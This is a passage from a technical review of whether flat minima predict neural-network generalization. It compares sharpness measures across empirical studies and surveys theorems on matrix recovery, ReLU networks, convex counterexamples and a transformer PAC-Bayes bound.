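The size of the disturbance usually matters far more than the choice between trace and λmax. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, the rate falls from 49.5% with the trace, which is no better than guessing, to 3.4% with its finite-scale version. The same change lowers the rate from 61.0% to 3.0% for VGG13 without batch normalization, but raises the rates for the vision transformer without layer normalization.

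The parameter norm contributes to these low rates. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, the trace alone puts 63.4% of pairs in the wrong order, the finite-scale trace 19.1% and the parameter norm 36.4%. If the parameter norm's errors were independent of the other measure's, the contradiction rate would be 49.8% with the trace and 11.9% with the finite-scale trace. The observed rate with the trace is almost the same, at 49.5%. With the finite-scale trace it is much lower, at 3.4%, so the finite-scale trace and the parameter norm rarely misorder the same pair.

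When measured alone, the adaptive trace and λmax each put more than half the pairs in the wrong order in 10 of 12 settings. The 12 include four more settings with AdamW on CIFAR-10. The share of pairs in the wrong order never differed between the two measures by more than 7.5 percentage points. The finite-scale trace did better than the ordinary trace in all 12 settings and better than the finite-scale λmax in 10.

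For WideResNet without batch normalization, no pair of measures worked well. The rate was about 31% when either finite-scale measure was paired with the function norm, and the lowest rate among all 16 pairs was 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the same measures are needed or something other than sharpness and complexity.

Pairing sharpness with the function norm gave the most stable results when different kinds of network were pooled. Across 309 networks covering four architectures and two optimizers, the finite-scale trace had a contradiction rate of 6.6% when paired with the function norm and 27.0% when paired with the parameter norm.

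### How confidence could produce these results

Cheng and colleagues defined the gap as test loss minus training loss, not as a difference in error rates, so a network's confidence affects it directly. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a training example a score of 4 in favour of the correct class, and misclassifies a test example with a score of −2. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both scores but changes no prediction.

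| Quantity | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the misclassified test example | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| Curvature of the training loss with respect to the original score | 0.0177 | 0.0013 |
| Rise in training loss if a disturbance moves the original score from 4 to −2 | 2.11 | 4.02 |

Doubling the scores nearly doubles the test loss, while the curvature falls 13-fold. Greater confidence therefore widens the generalization gap but makes the network look flatter, so the trace ranks the two versions in the wrong order. Measuring sharpness with a disturbance large enough to cause mistakes ranks them correctly, because it produces the same kind of confident error that raises the test loss.

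This mechanism could explain why the infinitesimal measures often did worse than guessing and the finite-scale ones did well. It would also explain why the function norm helps, since doubling the scores doubles that norm too. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, replacing the parameter norm with the function norm lowers the trace's contradiction rate from 49.5% to 4.1% without changing the size of the disturbance. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it remains possible because their limit on the training loss allows losses of both 0.01 and 0.0001.

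### Where the studies agree and why they differ

Converting each τ to the share of pairs in the wrong order puts several of the results on one scale. Guessing gives 50%.

| Study and networks | Measure | Compared with | Wrong order, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, convolutional networks | Worst-case disturbance that causes 10% error, relative to each weight | Gap in error | 26 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 settings | Finite-scale trace | Gap in loss | 6 to 46 |
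| Cheng and colleagues, 12 settings | Finite-scale λmax | Gap in loss | 12 to 55 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 settings | Adaptive trace | Gap in loss | 39 to 85 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 settings | Adaptive λmax | Gap in loss | 39 to 79 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, ResNets on CIFAR-10 | Worst-case adaptive sharpness, two versions | Test error | 35 and 68 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, transformers on CIFAR-10 | Worst-case adaptive sharpness, raw outputs | Test error | 84 |
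| Andriushchenko and colleagues, BERT | Worst-case adaptive sharpness | Test error | 48 or more |

The results agree most on the size of the disturbance. Curvature at a single point predicted generalization poorly for Kaur and colleagues and for Cheng and colleagues, while large disturbances predicted it well in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues and again in 2026. The early results of Keskar and colleagues, who compared two batch sizes, also came from actual rises in loss rather than derivatives. But Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several radii, as well as average-case measures, and found that none predicted generalization well, so using a larger disturbance is not enough by itself.

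The settings that varied between networks explain more of the difference. Cheng and colleagues varied four settings that, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, mostly control the noise in SGD. In the 2023 experiments, sharpness also correlated with test error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup, but not across groups that differed in them. Similarly, three of the four sharpness measures in the 2019 experiments had a negative τ for dropout. Sharpness seems to predict generalization best among networks trained with one recipe, and to fail when the recipes use different methods of preventing overfitting.

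How well the two measures predict generalization also depends on the architecture. For Cheng and colleagues' vision transformer, the finite-scale trace alone misordered 26.6% of pairs, and the finite-scale λmax misordered 55.3%. The worst-case measure that Andriushchenko and colleagues emphasized is closer to λmax than to the trace, which makes their weak results on transformers less surprising. However, their average-case measures didn't do consistently better.

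It is unclear how much of the success in 2026 depends on measuring the gap in loss. Jiang and colleagues got good results with the gap in error, so confidence can't fully explain why large disturbances work. To measure its contribution, one could rescale the last layer of each network until they all have the same training loss, then compare the finite-scale trace with both the gap in loss and the gap in error.

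## What has been proved about flat minima and generalization

A theorem can isolate the effect of flatness on generalization, which experiments on trained networks can't easily do. Researchers have proved that a network at the minimum with the smallest Hessian trace, or at one with a small λmax, does well on new data in some settings and can fail completely in others.

The reason for the difference shows up in a formula for the trace. When a network with one output fits its n training examples exactly under squared loss,

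tr(H) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the weights. For the two-weight network this gradient is (b, a), which gives the familiar a² + b². The formula contains only training inputs. A small trace means that small weight changes hardly affect the outputs on those inputs, and any conclusion about new inputs needs a further assumption about the architecture or the data.

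Flatness can affect generalization only if more than one function fits the training data. In the regression problem that Marion and Chizat study, every minimum computes the same function, so the flattest one generalizes no better than the others.

### Recovering a low-rank matrix

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that reconstruct an unknown matrix M from measurements, each a weighted sum of M's entries. The network stores its guess as a product LRᵀ of two weight matrices. Many guesses fit all the measurements because there are fewer measurements than entries. M has a low rank r, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same r rows.

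If the weights in each measurement are independent Gaussian numbers and the number of measurements is at least a constant times rd, the flattest minimum recovers M exactly with high probability. Here r is the rank of M and d is the length of its longer side. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, rd is 5,000, while the matrix has a million entries. Ding and colleagues measure flatness with a scaled trace of the Hessian, which is the ordinary trace divided by d when M is square.

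The mechanism is the same as in the two-weight network, where a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. For matrices, the minimum of ‖L‖² + ‖R‖² for a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The Hessian trace has this form, except that the measurements rescale L and R slightly. Minimizing a sum of singular values tends to set many of them to zero, which lowers the rank.

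A 2 × 2 matrix shows the effect. Suppose three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth, x, is unknown. The network can fit the three known entries with any x, but the lowest trace it can reach depends on x:

| Fourth entry x | Rank | Lowest trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |

The flattest fit fills in 1, the only value that gives a matrix of rank 1. Choosing the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries would fill in 0 instead.

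The result depends on the restricted isometry property, which requires the average squared measurement of every low-rank matrix to be close to the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Any low-rank matrix whose measurements are all near zero must then have entries near zero, so two low-rank matrices that agree on the training data must be close in every entry. The property fails when the task is to fill in a matrix's missing entries, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but measurements of zero. For that problem, Ding and colleagues proved only approximate recovery, though the flattest solutions were exact in their simulations.

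Ding and colleagues extended exact recovery to a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, if the inputs are Gaussian and the output weights are fixed at 1 or −1. This network is still far from a trained classifier. The theorems also assume labels without noise. With noisy labels, a perfect fit may reproduce the noise, so they look for the flattest weights among those whose error is no larger than the noise.

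### Deeper linear networks

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, replaced the two weight matrices with a product of L matrices. If the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property with error δ, the lowest trace for a given d₀ × d_L product M is within a factor of 1 ± δ of

L (d₀d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖∗^(2−2/L),

where ‖M‖∗ is the nuclear norm. This expression rises with the nuclear norm at any depth of two or more, so the flattest solution nearly minimizes that norm. With δ = 0.1, its nuclear norm is at most 22% above the smallest possible.

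In their experiments, they trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on 600 measurements of a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3. They used label noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step and, at small learning rates, gradually lowers the trace once the network fits the data. The trace and the nuclear norm fell together, and the nuclear norm reached the smallest value possible for a solution that fits the data. The test loss fell sharply, while SGD without label noise ended with a much higher test loss. Another of their theorems implies that the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries would on average have 83% of the test loss of a network that always outputs zero.

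The preference for simple solutions depends on the architecture. Ding and colleagues also analysed diagonal linear networks with k weights per coefficient instead of two. The lowest trace is then roughly proportional to Σ|xᵢ|^(2−2/k), where xᵢ is the i-th coefficient. As k grows from 2, the sum changes from Σ|xᵢ|, which favours few nonzero coefficients, toward Σxᵢ², which favours many small ones. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) give a flatter solution than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) up to k = 4, but a sharper one from k = 5. In their simulations, the flattest solution recovered the true coefficients at k = 2 and became much less accurate as k increased.

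Full weight matrices avoid this reversal because the trace also includes curvature along off-diagonal weights, even when those weights are zero. But the result also depends on the measurements, since Gatmiry and colleagues found the same drift toward a sum of squares in full networks when the only measurement matrix was the identity.

### Two-layer ReLU networks

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that a small change in architecture can change whether every flattest minimum generalizes. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The table shows whether every flattest minimum generalizes and whether SAM with one example per update, the version that lowers the trace, found a network that generalizes.

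| Two-layer ReLU network | All flattest minima generalize | SAM generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Without bias terms, the flattest minima have an expected squared error of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of examples n is somewhat larger than d. In this architecture, a low trace limits the total size of the neurons' weights, which limits how complicated the function can be.

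The proof for batch normalization needs the stricter assumption that each pattern of the irrelevant inputs in the training set appears with all four combinations of the first two inputs. SAM generalized even without this condition. In the trained network, the weights attached to each of the first two inputs had a norm of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

A network with bias terms can memorize its training examples by using one neuron for each, with the bias set so that the neuron activates on that example and on no other possible input. The network then outputs the correct answer on every training example and 0 on every other input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

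This memorizing network is also as flat as any network that fits the data. If one neuron is active on a training example, with outgoing weight v and activation h, the squared length of the output's gradient is (d + 1)v² + h². Since vh has to equal 1 or −1, this sum is at least 2√(d + 1), and suitable weights reach this limit. The same limit holds if several neurons are active. Wen and colleagues also constructed a four-neuron network that reaches the limit and computes the correct answer for every input. For d = 30, both networks have a trace of 11.1, so the trace can't be used to distinguish perfect generalization from pure memorization.

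A neuron without a bias can't isolate a single example. If it is inactive on an input x, it is normally active on −x, so it responds to about half of all possible inputs. What it learns from the training examples therefore affects its output on many new ones.

In experiments with d = 30 and 100 examples, SAM reached a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay on the network with biases, but it generalized much worse. Its performance on new data declined after 4,000 passes through the training data. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function gave similar results.

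With simplified layer normalization, which divides the hidden activations by their overall length, a memorizing network is again among the flattest. Yet SAM found a network that generalized almost perfectly. A low trace can't explain this, because the memorizing network's trace is just as low. Something else about SAM's updates or the starting weights must have led it to a good solution, but Wen and colleagues don't identify what. More generally, when SAM lowers the trace and improves accuracy, the lower trace may not have caused the improvement.

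The memorizing construction needs at least as many hidden neurons as examples, and no training input may lie inside the region spanned by the others. High-dimensional inputs often meet the second condition. But many modern networks have fewer neurons per layer than training examples, and training may not find a memorizing solution even when one exists.

### Stable minima in high dimension

Training rarely finds the flattest minimum, but full-batch gradient descent at learning rate η keeps λmax close to or below 2/η. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examines what this weaker condition guarantees for two-layer ReLU networks with biases and squared loss. The networks don't have to fit their training data exactly.

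For inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the condition implies that the generalization gap shrinks toward zero as the number of training examples n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) up to logarithmic factors. But when d is above 1, the gap in the worst case shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at this faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples for d = 10 and 47 million times as many for d = 50. Halving a gap that shrinks as 1/√n takes only four times as many.

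A flat minimum can be such a poor solution because the Hessian averages over examples. For the same curvature, the output's gradient on an example can be 100 times as long if a neuron is active only on that example as it could be if the neuron were active on all 10,000. In high dimensions, a neuron can separate a few points near the edge of the ball from the rest along many directions. Liang and colleagues use the term "neural shattering" for the result, in which neurons with large weights each respond to very few examples. The memorizing network of Wen and colleagues is an extreme case.

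Weight decay penalizes large weights even in neurons that are rarely active, and its guarantees don't worsen exponentially as the dimension grows. In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate ended with a mean squared error of about 1.1, compared with 0.055 for training with weight decay.

Real networks plausibly meet the condition on λmax, at least with full-batch training. The assumption that inputs are spread evenly over a ball is less realistic. Images and text have far more structure, so flatness may give stronger guarantees for them than these rates.

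### Counterexamples in convex problems

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) shows that flatness can fail to ensure good generalization even with convex losses, which have no separate valleys or saddle points. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the complicated loss landscapes of neural networks. The paper's definition of flatness is also much stricter than a low trace. It requires the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum, so the trace and λmax at the minimum are both zero.

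In their example, the model has 2ⁿ ordinary weights, where n is the number of training examples, and one extra weight. Each example counts a random half of the ordinary weights and always counts the extra one. Its loss is

½ max(0, s − ρ)²,

where s is the length of the vector of counted weights. The chance that all n examples skip a particular ordinary weight is 1 in 2ⁿ, but there are 2ⁿ such weights. With 10 examples and 1,024 ordinary weights, the chance that the examples skip at least one of them is 63%.

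When ρ = 0.1, setting a skipped weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives a flat minimum, because the training loss is zero there and at every point within a distance of 0.1. The loss on a new example includes the skipped weight half the time, and the average loss on new examples is 0.20, half the largest possible when the weight vector has a length of at most 1. If the extra weight is instead set to 0.1 and all others to 0, the loss is zero on both the training data and new data, but this minimum is sharp because the training loss rises as soon as the extra weight grows.

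Setting every weight to zero gives another flat minimum, which also generalizes perfectly. Schliserman and colleagues therefore asked which kind of minimum a flatness-seeking algorithm would find. They proved that gradient descent on the worst-case loss within a radius r can reach a flat minimum with a high loss on new data if r is somewhat larger than ρ. SAM can also generalize poorly, and in some problems it ends at a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Under the same general assumptions, ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size and number of steps achieves an expected loss on the order of 1/n.

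These theorems rule out a general guarantee that flat minima generalize, even for convex losses. They are weak evidence about networks in use, because the constructions need so many weights. With a trillion weights, the first construction works for at most 39 training examples.

### A bound for transformers

Lintilhac and Shaikh derived a PAC-Bayes bound for small transformers that learn functions of T bits. Each function is a weighted sum of ω parity terms, and each term depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier, this one applies to a network with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to its weights, and it grows with both the Hessian trace and the weight norm.

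Lintilhac and Shaikh use the operator norm to bound the remainder, the part of the rise in loss that the trace formula misses because the noise changes the Hessian. For any symmetric matrix A, εᵀAε is at most ‖A‖‖ε‖², and the average of ‖ε‖² is σ² times the number of weights. They apply this to the Hessian at the disturbed weights. The estimate is very loose because it uses the largest curvature for every direction.

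The bound on the trace comes from a transformer built by hand. Its first attention layer averages the D bits of each term, the next layer converts this average into the term's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd), and a second attention layer adds up the terms. The trace is at most a constant times ωD³ for any T. It grows with D because the middle layer has to switch between 0 and 1 more often over the same range of averages, so its slopes must be steeper.

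The bound is informative only when ω and D are small. With T = 20, D = 2 and ω = 10, the fully proved version requires about 2 billion training examples, roughly 2,000 times the number of possible inputs. A second version replaces the proved limit on the remainder with a value measured on the hand-built transformer. This version is informative with 8,192 examples, but it is not fully proved because the measurement covers only a sample of functions and disturbances.

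Lintilhac and Shaikh also used the bound to explain why intermediate steps help a transformer compute the parity of all T bits. In a single pass, D equals T, and the error bound grows at least exponentially with T. If the model writes out the parity after each bit, every step involves only two bits, and by their analysis the bound grows linearly with T. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so comparing them doesn't prove that the single-pass model does worse.

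All these results assume that the trained transformer fits its data exactly, and that its weight norm and average trace under noise are no larger than those of the hand-built one. Minimizing a weighted sum of the loss, the norm and the trace wouldn't guarantee this, because training could reduce one at the expense of another. In the paper's experiments with small transformers, however, the norm and the trace at the trained weights were both about 100 times lower than in the hand-built version. It is unknown whether this holds for language models. The construction also omits layer normalization and allows only positive coefficients on the parity terms, all with the same D.

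Even under these assumptions, the trace alone doesn't guarantee generalization, because the bound also needs a limit on the weight norm.
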